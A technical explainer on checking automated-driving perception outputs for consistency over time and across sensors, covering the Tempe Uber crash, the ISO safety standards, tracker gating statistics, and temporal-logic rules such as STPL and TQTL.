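# Checking AI Predictions in Driving Systems for Consistency over Time and Across Sensors

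## What a driving system predicts and how a check can catch its errors

An automated vehicle uses neural networks to work out where other cars and pedestrians are and which way they are heading. Developers test these networks on recordings that people have labelled by hand, but on the road the vehicle has no labels to compare its predictions with. Consistency checks are a partial substitute. A *temporal check* tests whether predictions from successive frames fit together. A frame is one camera image, or one sweep of a radar or lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), along with the predictions the software makes from it. A *spatial check* tests whether predictions about the same space fit together, usually predictions from different sensors. The *monitor* is the component that runs these checks while the vehicle drives and raises an alarm when they fail.

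### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (HAR-19/03, 2019) reconstructs from the vehicle's data how the system classified her as the vehicle approached at about 44 mph (71 km/h).

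| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other, meaning unknown object (from lidar, as are all later entries) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the neighbouring lane |
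| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the Volvo's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane |

The system located her almost throughout, but its method of predicting paths failed to capture her movement. It combined a typical goal for the object's class (a vehicle in a lane will probably follow the lane) with the object's tracking history, the list of places where the sensors had already found it. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded that history and treated her as a new object, and it assumed by default that most new objects were stationary. The labels that lasted long enough to build up some history were "vehicle" and "bicycle", and for those the software predicted that she would travel along the lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and the design did not account for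 jaywalking.

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to respond with a one-second pause, called action suppression, during which the vehicle would not brake while the system verified the hazard or the human operator took over. The pause was meant to prevent violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. The system did not alert the operator when the pause began, and the Volvo travelled roughly 19 metres before it ended. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if it could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, so 0.2 seconds before impact it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, at 39 mph.

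The NTSB gave the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors, so the crash can't be blamed on flickering labels alone. But by 3.9 seconds before impact, when the Volvo was still about 74 metres away, the label had already changed from vehicle to unknown object and back. Under Uber's own limits on braking force and on how fast that force could build up, stopping from the Volvo's speed at that point takes a little over 40 metres. It is less clear whether two label changes justify a hard stop. Engineers usually want an inconsistency to last for some number of frames first (a *persistence rule*), and each frame of waiting leaves less distance in which to stop.

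Uber later removed the pause, kept the tracking history when a label changed, and allowed for pedestrians who cross mid-block. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Uber tested all the changes together, so we can't tell from the simulation how much the retained history contributed. Uber also reported no rise in false alarms without the pause, though its test vehicles were by then driving no faster than 25 mph.

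### From sensor to brakes

Most such vehicles process sensor data in the same main stages. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide for the British standards body BSI, Hawkins (2025) describes these stages for a camera that looks for traffic signs. Software first evens out the image's brightness, removes sensor noise and resizes the image. It may also reject a frame that is too dark or comes from a damaged camera. The detector then draws a box around each object it finds and assigns the object a class. The result is a *detection*, a statement that an object of some class is at some place.

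Detections from this camera and from other channels go into an object database. A *tracker* links detections that seem to belong to the same object and estimates where that object is going. The database has limited space, so the software also has to merge some entries and discard others. The planner uses the database as its model of the surroundings and chooses a manoeuvre, which the control electronics turn into steering and braking.

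The planner works from the list of objects, never from the image. If the detector misses a cyclist, the list won't include the cyclist unless the tracker keeps an entry from earlier frames or another sensor adds one. Errors can also arise after detection. In the Tempe crash, the lidar repeatedly detected the woman, but the software mishandled her tracking history.

A vehicle captures many frames of the same object as it approaches, which makes it harder to specify how good a detector must be. Hawkins derives an example requirement that the network shall correctly detect stop signs in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres. A detector that misses one frame in twenty at every sign meets this requirement, and its vehicle stops at every sign. If each sign appears in about the same number of frames, a detector that misses one sign in twenty in every frame and makes no other errors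 also meets it, but its vehicle drives through the missed sign. The percentage omits how the errors are spread over time, which a temporal check examines.

### How a detection can be wrong

A *missed detection*, or false negative, is a real object that the network does not report. A *false detection*, or false positive, is a reported object that is not there. A detection can also be misplaced (the right object in the wrong position) or misclassified (the wrong class in the right position). All four can be dangerous. Hawkins points out that a vehicle braking for a nonexistent stop sign risks a rear-end collision, and a sign reported a few metres off may seem to apply to the wrong road. His example allows an error of 1.2 metres.

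Many errors do no harm, however. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020), from Volkswagen and the car-parts maker Valeo, uses "error" for a wrong output from the network and "failure" for a malfunction of the whole driving system, such as needless braking. Whether an error leads to a failure depends on the situation. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), from the supplier Bosch, gives the example of an unfamiliar sign that requires drivers to stop. If the network mistakes it for another sign that also requires a stop, the vehicle still behaves correctly.

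The Bosch paper also describes the pattern that makes temporal checks attractive. The image may barely change over a short video sequence, yet the network may detect an object only sporadically, or its confidence in the object may vary widely. The paper classifies this as brittleness, a large change in output after a small change in input.

Confidence scores don't remove the need for separate checks, because they can't warn of a missed object. Detectors attach a score, commonly between 0 and 1, to each detection, and a low score could serve as a warning that the detection is wrong. A missed object produces no detection and therefore no score. Detectors normally drop weak candidates before passing on their results, so the planner receives no entry for a missed pedestrian, just as it would if the road were empty.

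The scores of reported objects are unreliable as well. Many networks compute them with the softmax function, which turns the raw outputs z₁, …, zₙ for n classes into

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)).

Softmax values always add up to one over a fixed list of classes, even for an object that belongs to none of them, and one of those classes may still score high. For this reason, Abrecht and colleagues warn against reading softmax values as the probability that a prediction is correct. Developers can calibrate the scores by adjusting them until, for example, detections scored at 0.9 are right about nine times in ten. But calibration degrades on inputs unlike the training data, where a warning would be most useful. Sämann and colleagues also note that networks tend to be overconfident and make some false predictions with high confidence.

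### What a contradiction proves

Consistency checks use knowledge that does not come from the network. Physical objects persist and move within limits of speed and acceleration, and a solid object occupies one place at a time. If two predictions cannot both be true under these constraints, at least one is wrong, and the monitor can detect this without knowing the correct answer.

The simplest example is a limit on how far an object can move between frames. Let p₁ and p₂ be the reported positions of one object in two successive frames, Δt the time between the frames, v the highest plausible speed for the object's class, and e an allowance for measurement error. Then the distance between p₁ and p₂ should not exceed v·Δt + e. At ten frames per second, a person sprinting at 8 metres per second covers 0.8 metres between frames. If a pedestrian's reported position jumps by five metres, either a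 position is wrong or the tracker has joined two different people. Some checks need only one frame. Sämann and colleagues mention pedestrians of impossible size or at physically impossible positions.

A contradiction between predictions does not show which one is wrong. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian in frames 1, 2 and 4 but not in frame 3. It may have missed a real person once, or reported a non-existent person three times. All four predictions may also be correct, because a van hid the person in frame 3. In that case the error is in the check, which assumed that the pedestrian stayed in view. Every check relies on assumptions like this and raises false alarms when they fail.

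The Tempe crash also shows how sensors can disagree. The radar's first detection of the woman included an estimate of her speed. Less than half a second later, the lidar detected her too, but the system treated this detection as a new, unknown object without a velocity and predicted that it would stand still. A spatial check could have compared the two. On the forward camera's recording, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, about three seconds after the lidar first detected her. At night, a camera's failure to show an object is weak evidence against a lidar detection, and a rule that made the vehicle wait until the two sensors agreed would have delayed its response by those three seconds.

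A contradiction between predictions shows that at least one is wrong, but agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right. A detector that misses the same pedestrian in every frame is consistent over time, and two sensors can both miss her or both report her in the same wrong place. Consistency checks catch errors that vary between frames or between sensors, but they miss errors that persist over time and are shared across sensors.

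### Which safety standard covers what

In car industry terms, a monitor can be part of a *safety mechanism*. CCAM Taxonomy's *Safety mechanism* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, defines this, following the standard ISO 26262, as a technical solution that detects and mitigates or tolerates faults, or controls or avoids failures, so that the system keeps working as intended or reaches a safe state. Detecting a fault is not enough to achieve this, because the system must also react within the *fault tolerant time interval*, the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts.

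The word "fault" is hard to apply to neural networks. ISO 26262 (International Organization for Standardization, 2018) addresses random hardware failures and systematic failures, such as those from programming mistakes. But a network can miss a pedestrian even when its hardware works and its code has no mistakes. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure at any point on the Tempe trip.

ISO 21448 covers the remaining cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It describes a chain of events, which Abrecht and colleagues apply to neural networks. A triggering condition, such as a sticker on a stop sign, activates a weakness in the network. The network then produces an *output insufficiency*, a wrong or inadequate output even though nothing has broken. This may cause the vehicle to behave hazardously.

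The two standards can lead to different conclusions about the same function. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm, analysed a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. They considered a case in which the software mistakes a road beside the motorway for the motorway and offers the feature there. Under ISO 26262, the hazard was rated "QM", below the lowest of the four safety integrity levels, partly because the driver remains responsible. Under ISO 21448, the same event needed further risk assessment because it could cause severe injury and drivers could not always control it. To address the hazard, they required "diverse sensing procedures" that use satellite positioning, camera and radar together to confirm the vehicle's location.

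ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, tailors or extends ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of an AI system and ISO 21448 to cover its insufficiencies, without replacing either. It leaves vehicle-level hazard analysis to those two standards and related ones. Not every use of AI in a car needs all three documents. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study on estimating a battery's charge, does not use ISO 21448 because the system has no complex sensors. Camera and lidar perception, however, is within ISO 21448's scope.

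ISO/PAS 8800 applies both to AI that performs a driving function and to AI that serves as a safety mechanism, so it also covers a monitor that is itself a neural network. Clause 10 covers measures in the system's architecture and in how developers build and train it. An informative annex, which sets no requirements, covers the same subject. As Hawkins restates the requirements, developers must define sufficient measures of either kind, or a combination, to meet the AI safety requirements and reduce the risk from remaining AI errors. They must also argue that the measures they chose are effective. ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't set detailed requirements on the product because, according to its introduction, applications vary too widely and the technology changes too fast. A company that relies on a temporal check therefore has to make its own case for how many errors the check catches and how quickly.

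ISO changed the document's status to "to be revised" on 10 February 2026. The project record lists two preliminary items for a successor, 8800-1 and 8800-2, as abandoned. The 2024 edition is still the published one.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) raises a more basic objection. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates and other targets for the AI component. The paper argues that no such breakdown exists for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves under set conditions and hand back to a human on request. Hawkins's stop-sign example depends on this step. It derives the figure of 95% of frames from a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, using assumptions about frame rate, speed, braking performance and how many detections the planner needs before it acts.

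## Checking each detection against the one predicted from earlier frames

A monitor that only limits speed will accept large jumps in a car's reported position. At ten frames per second, a limit of 50 metres per second allows a jump of five metres between frames. The tracker has already estimated the car's speed and direction from earlier frames, so it can predict the next position more precisely, often to within a metre or so. The monitor can then compare the new detection with that prediction.

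This comparison uses only the detector's outputs, so engineers can add it to any detector without access to the network's internals. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) classifies such monitors, which work independently of the network, as external.

### From prediction to threshold

The procedure comes from object tracking, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) sets out its standard form. The first step corrects for the vehicle's own motion. A parked car seems to approach a moving camera, so the software uses an estimate of the vehicle's position and heading to convert detections into coordinates fixed to the ground. *Referring Multi-Object Tracking in Moving-Camera Videos via Global Motion Compensation* (2026) reports that after a correction of this kind, a parked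 car has almost no velocity left, while a moving car still has some. Removing the correction lowered the HOTA score for tracking moving objects from 37.0 to 32.4. HOTA runs to 100 and combines how well a tracker finds objects, locates them and keeps their identities distinct.

Any error in the motion estimate carries over into the correction. An error of one degree in the vehicle's heading shifts an object 40 metres away by 0.7 metres to the side. *Foundation4D* (2026) isolated this effect by keeping perfect boxes and identities and replacing only the vehicle's true positions with estimated ones. HOTA fell from 100 to 83.8. With real detections the drop was smaller, from 43.6 to 40.5, probably because other errors already dominated. The first result is more worrying for a monitor because it means correct detections can look displaced.

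Next, the tracker predicts where each known object should be. The simplest model assumes constant velocity, so an object at position p with velocity v should be at p + v·Δt after a time Δt. Most trackers make this prediction with a Kalman filter, which also computes its uncertainty. The uncertainty grows with every prediction and shrinks when a matching detection arrives.

The tracker then decides which new detection belongs to which known object. For boxes in an image, a common measure of fit is intersection over union (IoU):

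IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B).

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. It drops quickly when narrow boxes are offset sideways. If a pedestrian's box is 30 pixels wide and the prediction is 10 pixels off to the side, the IoU is only 0.5. The Hungarian algorithm then matches detections to predictions so that the total cost of the pairs is as low as possible. The cost of a pair can be 1 − IoU.

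Overlap takes no account of how accurate the prediction ought to be. A statistical score does, by dividing the squared difference between detection and prediction by its expected variance:

d² = (z − ẑ)² / S.

Here z is the measured position, ẑ is the predicted position, and S is the variance of the prediction plus the variance of the detector's errors. With several coordinates, S becomes a matrix and the score is (z − ẑ)ᵀS⁻¹(z − ẑ). If the model is right and the errors follow a normal distribution, the score follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the threshold. In that case, 95% of correct detections score below 3.84 for one coordinate and below 5.99 for two.

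Suppose a car drives at 15 metres per second towards a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead. At ten frames per second, the car covers 1.5 metres between frames, so the tracker predicts that the vehicle will be 38.5 metres away in the next frame. If the variance is 0.25 square metres for the detector's errors and 0.09 square metres for the prediction's, then S = 0.34 square metres.

| Detected distance | Difference from prediction | Score | Result at 3.84 |
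|---|---|---|---|
| 38.0 m | 0.5 m | 0.25 / 0.34 = 0.74 | Passes |
| 33.0 m | 5.5 m | 30.25 / 0.34 = 89 | Fails |

Any distance within about 1.14 metres of the prediction passes. If the tracker did not correct for the car's own motion, it would predict that the vehicle stays at 40 metres, and a correct detection at 38.5 metres would score 6.6 and fail. This error grows with the car's speed. *Stable at Any Speed* (2025) reports that trackers with simple, fixed motion models and without this correction lose objects and swap their identities when the car drives fast.

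Trackers usually apply the threshold before matching, as a *gate* that rules out implausible pairs. The stationary vehicle then has no detection in this frame, and the detection at 33 metres has no known object to match, so the tracker may start a new object there. Because the mismatch never shows up as a large difference, a monitor has to check for unmatched objects and detections as well as the scores.

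### How much the threshold lets through

A 95% threshold rejects 5% of correct detections by design. At ten frames per second, each object produces one false rejection every two seconds if the errors are independent from frame to frame. A busy street has dozens of objects. Raising the threshold to 99% cuts the rate to one every ten seconds per object but lets larger errors pass. In the example, the limit would rise from 1.14 to about 1.5 metres, and the detection at 33 metres would still fail by a wide margin. A single-frame threshold therefore works well for gross errors but poorly for errors about as large as the detector's normal noise.

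The gate also distorts any statistics that engineers collect from the detections it accepts. For example, they might monitor a detector's health by watching for a rise in the average score of matched detections. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) shows that this average is too low even when the model is perfect, because the gate has already removed the high scores. For two coordinates, the average should be 2, but a 95% gate lowers it to 1.685. If two independent candidates fall inside the gate and the tracker takes the nearer one, the average drops to 0.91.

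The bias matters when software uses these scores to adjust its own settings. In Or's simulation of 1,200 runs, a tracker tuned its estimate of the sensor noise until the accepted scores matched the textbook value. The estimate settled at about 80% of the true noise variance, which tightened the gate. All the measurements were valid, but the tracker accepted only 91% of them instead of the intended 95%. Dividing the scores by a correction factor (0.842 here) before tuning brought the noise estimate to within about 4% of the true value. A monitor that uses average scores needs the same correction, or a detector that has become noisier may still look normal.

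### Hidden, braking and new objects

A failed check can mean that either the detector or the prediction is wrong. The most common difficult case is occlusion, such as when a van hides a pedestrian. The tracker then has no detection to match, so it usually *coasts*, meaning it keeps moving the object along its predicted path for a limited time and deletes it if no detection appears.

The check gets weaker while a track coasts without new detections. *Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing* (2025) describes giving an object without recent corrections a larger matching region to reflect the growing uncertainty. Suppose the estimate of the other vehicle's speed has a standard deviation of 1 metre per second in the example. After one second without detections, S has grown from 0.34 to about 1.34, and the check accepts differences of up to 2.3 metres. After three seconds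 it accepts differences of almost 6 metres, so the 5.5-metre error that scored 89 would pass.

Sudden manoeuvres cause little prediction error if detections arrive in every frame. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared is only 4 centimetres from its constant-velocity prediction after a tenth of a second. If it is hidden behind a van for a full second, it is 4 metres off, which scores 12 in the widened gate, and the monitor rejects a correct detection. Engineers can set the filter to expect harder braking, but this widens the gate further. Gammelli and colleagues recommend starting with constant velocity and moving to models with turns or acceleration only if the scores suggest a benefit. *PlugTrack* (2025) also uses the scores to assess predictions. It computes them separately for a box's position, width and height over the last three frames to judge when to rely on the Kalman filter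 and when on a learned motion predictor. *PlugTrack* treats a high score as evidence against the prediction, whereas a monitor would treat it as evidence against the detection, and the score alone isn't enough to determine which interpretation is right.

Wrong matches are harder to notice because they produce good scores. If two pedestrians walk close together and the detector misses one, the tracker may match the remaining detection to the missed pedestrian's track. That pair can pass the check, while the track of the pedestrian who was detected goes unmatched. When two people cross paths, the tracker can similarly swap their identities and assign each the other's velocity. Gammelli and colleagues describe two remedies. The tracker can spread the update over several plausible matches, weighted by probability, or it can compare appearance, such as the colour of clothing, as well as position.

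An object that has just entered the view has no prediction to check against, so a real cyclist coming out of a side street and a false detection both start as detections without a track. Trackers commonly confirm a new object only after detecting it in a set number of recent frames, which filters out brief false detections but delays the response to real cyclists. The check cannot find an object that the detector never reports, because that object has no track.

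### When the tracker covers for the detector

Coasting is useful to the planner because it keeps a pedestrian on the object list when the detector fails for a frame or two. *Ego-Motion Aware Target Prediction Module for Robust Multi-Object Tracking* (2024) describes how the prediction module supplies a missed object's location until the detector finds it again or the track ends. But the tracker's output is then a smooth, consistent path even where the locations are only predicted, so a monitor has to compare the tracks with the raw detections to catch the detector's failures.

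In *Failing to Learn*, Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017) built an early error finder using a tracker that follows patches of the image from frame to frame. They matched its tracks to the current detections, requiring an IoU of at least 0.5, and treated each unmatched track as a possible missed car. Many of these candidates were false because the tracker had failed and left duplicate tracks or loose boxes, so they trained a classifier to separate real misses from false ones. Its features included the candidate's size, its confidence and how much it overlapped with other boxes.

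They measured the result by average precision, which is 1 if every real miss ranks above every false candidate. On KITTI, a set of real driving recordings, treating all candidates as misses gave 0.65 to 0.87 for three detectors of the time. The classifier, trained only on images from a video game, raised this to between 0.87 and 0.94. These scores don't count missed cars that the tracker never proposed as candidates. The researchers also point out that a detector that finds a car ten frames after it pulls out of a driveway may be too late.

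Coasting also rests on an assumption about how detectors fail. Standard trackers treat misses as independent, so a long run of them counts as evidence that the object has gone. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) assumes instead that misses and false detections persist under certain conditions, and changes the tracker's probabilities to match. This also matters for monitoring, because once the tracker deletes a pedestrian whom the detector keeps missing, there is no prediction to compare with the detector's output, and the check can no longer flag the error.

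### Checking against motion in the image

Evidence that the pedestrian is still there would make a missing detection easier to interpret. In *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection*, Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues (2024) look for it in *optical flow*, an estimate of how far each part of the image has moved since the previous frame. Their metric, c-flow, takes the median horizontal flow inside a pedestrian's box in the current frame and each of the five before it. If the pedestrian moves smoothly past the camera, these values should lie close to a straight line. A jump suggests an abrupt change, such as another object partly covering the pedestrian.

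The method fits a line to the values and sums their deviations from it into an error ε. It also takes the change Δd in the length of the box's diagonal, because a growing box captures more pixels and so changes the flow by itself. After normalising both, it computes

c-flow = sigmoid(Δd / ε), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The score lies between 0 and 1, and a low score means the detector has probably missed somebody. The published formula is incomplete. Signed deviations from an ordinary least-squares line always sum to zero, so the software presumably uses their magnitudes. The sigmoid falls below 0.5 only for negative inputs, so the low scores depend on a normalisation that the paper does not specify.

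When the detector gives no box in which to measure the flow, Lyssenko and colleagues construct one from earlier detections. They extend the path of the box's upper left corner to the current frame and keep the last known width and height. Two detections in the previous five frames are enough.

c-flow was tested offline on 142 pedestrian tracks from front-camera recordings in the Argoverse dataset, and its use in a moving vehicle is presented only as a future possibility. Among pedestrians less than two seconds from a possible collision, c-flow with a threshold of 0.1 flagged 88% of the misses and at most 1% of the correct detections. With a threshold of 0.3, it flagged all misses within one second of a possible collision and 94% of those between one and two seconds, along with up to 2% of correct detections. For pedestrians more than two seconds from a possible collision, the scores separated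 misses from correct detections less clearly.

For the missed pedestrians, these figures rely on boxes drawn by human labellers. With the constructed boxes instead, c-flow reached the same verdict for about 97% of the misses it had flagged with the labelled ones. But that comparison included only frames in which the detector had missed a real pedestrian, so it gives no false alarm rate for when a pedestrian walks out of view and the software keeps constructing a box, which a vehicle would encounter constantly. Occlusion also remains a problem, and was involved in 9 of 35 correct detections with misleadingly low scores. Another 12 were distant pedestrians with hardly any visible motion, and 14 had badly placed boxes.

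### Segmented images and faulty hardware

Some networks produce no boxes. A *segmentation* network assigns every pixel to a class such as road, car or person, and the monitor can compare the resulting regions instead. Turco, Fezza and colleagues (2025), in *APSS Metrics for Fault Detection*, use this to find hardware faults, such as a flipped bit in the memory that stores the network's weights. Their four measures are quick to compute for each frame:

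- Area is the number of pixels in a class.
- Position is the sum of the weights of those pixels, where the weights increase across the image.
- Symmetry is the weighted overlap between one half of the class's region and the mirror image of the other half.
- Shape is the number of right angles along the outlines in the whole image.

The first three have a lower and an upper limit for each class, and shape has one pair of limits for the whole image. Turco and colleagues took the limits from a fault-free network's output on the training images of Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. Any value outside its limits raises an alarm.

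To test the method, the researchers flipped the most significant bit of randomly chosen weights in a network called Fast-SCNN and labelled 68,001 of the resulting outputs by hand as critical or tolerable. The combined check caught 99.05% of the critical outputs and wrongly flagged 1.83% of the tolerable ones. Symmetry was the best single measure at 97.74%, and shape was the weakest at 56.76%. Using IoU averaged over the classes to compare each output with that of an undamaged copy of the network did slightly better than the combined check, at 99.40%, but a vehicle on the road has no undamaged copy for comparison.

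Many of these faults were easy to spot. In 43% of all outputs, the network had assigned every pixel to the same class, usually road, and these outputs make up about half of the critical ones. The limits are very wide, so they can miss subtler errors. A region of people can cover from zero to about 740,000 pixels, so the area check for that class still passes if every pedestrian disappears from the output. The lower limits on position and symmetry for people are also zero. If fault-free frames failed the checks as often as the tolerable outputs did, a camera running at ten frames per second would trigger a false alarm about every five and a half seconds.

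Comparing the same four measures between successive frames could close part of the gap. A region of people that covers 50,000 pixels in one frame should not cover zero a tenth of a second later, even though each value is normal on its own. However, a passing lorry can hide a whole group of people almost as fast. A permanent hardware fault may cause a jump when it first appears, but the same damaged network processes every later frame, and its outputs can be consistent with one another again. A comparison between frames would then have one chance to catch the fault, and after that only the limits within each frame could reveal it.

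## Rules that a sequence of detections must obey

A rule over several frames can describe patterns too long to see by comparing two neighbouring frames, such as a car that is present, then absent, then present again within half a second. Engineers write such rules in program code or in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences.

### Assertions in program code

Programmers use assertions to check conditions that should hold whenever their software works correctly. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to neural networks. A *model assertion* is a function that takes recent inputs and outputs of one or more networks and returns a severity score. The score can be a yes or no, or a count such as the number of flickering objects. Zero means that the function has flagged nothing.

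To define rules over time, the developer supplies two functions and a time T. One function gives each detection an identifier that should stay with the object from frame to frame. The other lists attributes that should stay the same, such as the object's class. The software then generates assertions that flag any object whose attributes change or that switches between present and absent more than once within T seconds.

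Suppose T is one second and the camera records ten frames per second. If the detector finds a car in frames 1 to 5, misses it in frames 6 and 7 and finds it again in frame 8, the two switches are 0.2 seconds apart and the assertion fires, but only at frame 8, when the detector has already recovered. If the detector misses the car for longer than a second, the switches don't fall within the same window and the assertion doesn't fire. This makes the rule more useful for finding errors in recordings than for warning a moving vehicle. Kang and colleagues had not thoroughly tested their assertions in real-time systems.

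They tried three assertions on street video, using a detector trained on still images. For each assertion, they checked 50 randomly chosen flagged cases by hand.

| Assertion | What it flags | Detector was wrong | Detector or identifier was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| flicker | An object that vanishes briefly | 96% | 100% |
| appear | An object that shows up briefly | 88% | 100% |
| multibox | Three boxes that largely overlap | 100% | Not applicable |

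The last two columns differ because of identifier errors. In 2 of the 50 flicker cases and 6 of the 50 appear cases, the detector was right but the software had confused one object with another.

The assertions also found errors that checking for low confidence would have missed, some of them around the 94th percentile of the detector's confidence. A missing box has no score, so for flicker the researchers averaged the scores of the boxes around the gap. They also retrained the detector on 750 frames with flicker and 250 random ones, using corrections that the software generated without human labelling. The detector's mean average precision on the street video rose from 34.4 to 49.9 out of 100.

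These precision figures don't measure how many of the detector's errors the assertions missed. The only comparable figure is for human labels. Kang and colleagues bought labels for 1,000 random frames of the street video and found that 32 of the 469 boxes had the wrong class. An assertion that a tracked object must keep the same label caught 4 of the 32, but it can't catch a label that is wrong in every frame.

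The flicker result also comes from street video rather than from a moving vehicle. For driving, the researchers used nuScenes, a dataset with camera images and lidar sweeps, but they considered its samples, which were half a second apart, too infrequent for the flicker rule.

### Translating a rule into temporal logic

In program code, "flicker" means whatever the programmer implemented. A temporal logic defines the meaning of each symbol in advance, so two engineers who read the same formula should expect the same alarms. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, introduce one such language, Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL). One of their example rules requires every object in a frame to reappear in the next two frames if these fall within one second. A direct translation is

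□ ∀Id₁@x. □((τ − x ≤ 1 ∧ F − x ≤ 2) → ∃Id₂. Id₁ = Id₂).

| Symbols | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □ | "Always": what follows must hold in the current frame and every later one |
| ∀Id₁@x | Take every object in the frame in turn, call it Id₁, and store the current frame as x |
| □ | Check what follows in the stored frame and every later one |
| τ − x ≤ 1 | At most one second has passed since frame x |
| ∧ | And |
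| F − x ≤ 2 | At most two frames have passed since frame x |
| → | If everything to the left holds, what follows must hold too |
| ∃Id₂. Id₁ = Id₂ | The frame being checked contains an object with the same identifier |

The operator that stores x is called a *freeze* operator. Without it, the monitor would have no fixed point from which to count frames and seconds. Temporal logic also has a "next" operator, ○, which moves exactly one frame ahead. With it, an engineer who doesn't need the time limit could write

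□ ∀Id₁. (○ ∃Id₂. Id₁ = Id₂) ∧ (○○ ∃Id₂. Id₁ = Id₂).

This version fails whenever the last frame of a recording contains an object, because no frame follows it. STPL therefore includes a weak "next" that counts as satisfied on the last frame.

At ten frames per second, the rule with the time limit covers the next two frames, which arrive after 0.1 and 0.2 seconds. If the camera stalls for 1.5 seconds, the next frame falls outside the limit and the rule passes even if every pedestrian has vanished. The rule fails whenever a car drives out of view, so a usable version needs an exception for objects near the edge of the image.

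The formula that Hekmatnejad and colleagues print adds the condition that Id₁ was absent from the previous frame, so it checks only objects that have just appeared, although their English sentence covers every object. Suppose the detector reports a pedestrian in frames 1 to 3, misses her in frame 4 and reports her again from frame 5 onwards. The direct translation of the English sentence fails, because she is present in frame 3 and absent in frame 4. The printed formula passes, because she was new in frame 1 and was detected again in frames 2 and 3, and she counts as new again in frame 5.

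Hekmatnejad and colleagues ran the printed formula on six frames from the KITTI driving recordings, with boxes from a detector called SqueezeDet. The data violated the rule because the pedestrian on the right of the first frame has identifier 4, and no object in the second frame does. But the second frame has a pedestrian box 16 pixels further right with identifier 3, so the detector had probably found the same person again and only the numbering was wrong. The researchers had assigned the identifiers by hand and note that some objects are not tracked correctly. As with the flicker assertion, a violation can reveal an error in the identifiers instead of the detections.

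### What the logics can express

Arizona State University's patent *Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles* defines an earlier language, Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), which had "always", the freeze operator and the ability to refer to every object in a frame. A TQTL formula evaluates to a number, which is positive if the data satisfy the rule and can indicate by how much.

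The patent's example concerns a cyclist whom the detector sometimes labels as a pedestrian. In the frame where the rule starts and the next five, the detector must either report the same object as a cyclist with confidence above 0.6 or report a pedestrian with confidence above 0.6 whose box centre is less than 40 pixels from the cyclist's original position. The example recording satisfies the rule with the second option added. But a recording would also satisfy the rule if the detector lost the cyclist and found a different person within 40 pixels. Those 40 pixels span four times as much of the road at a distance of 40 metres as at 10 metres.

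*Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems*, by Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues, used TQTL to compare SqueezeDet with another detector, YOLO, and showed that such rules can give useful information without correct labels. Such comparisons need care because a detector that reports no objects satisfies every rule that begins with "for all objects in the frame".

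TQTL can compare classes, confidences and distances, but it can't compute the region where two boxes overlap. STPL adds operations on regions, so an engineer can require a car's box to overlap with its own box from an earlier frame. Under one STPL rule, if an object with high confidence disappears while not near the image borders, another object must have hidden it. Hekmatnejad and colleagues applied this rule to KITTI's human labels and found inconsistent uses of the label "largely occluded" in 17 of 21 recordings. In one recording of 390 images, the check took less than two seconds and picked out three frames, each with a car whose label had changed from "partly occluded" to "largely occluded" since the previous frame.

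Both logics assume that a tracker has given each object a lasting identifier. STPL users can drop this assumption by looking for an object of the same class whose box overlaps the original object's box from the earlier frame. This makes the formula longer and works only if the frames are close enough in time for the boxes to overlap.

### Running the rules during a drive

STPL's monitor works on complete recordings. *PerceMon*, a tool by Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), checks rules as frames arrive. It uses an extension of TQTL that adds operations on regions, and it keeps only as many frames in memory as the rule needs. If a rule refers to the next two frames, the tool has to wait 0.2 seconds for them at ten frames per second.

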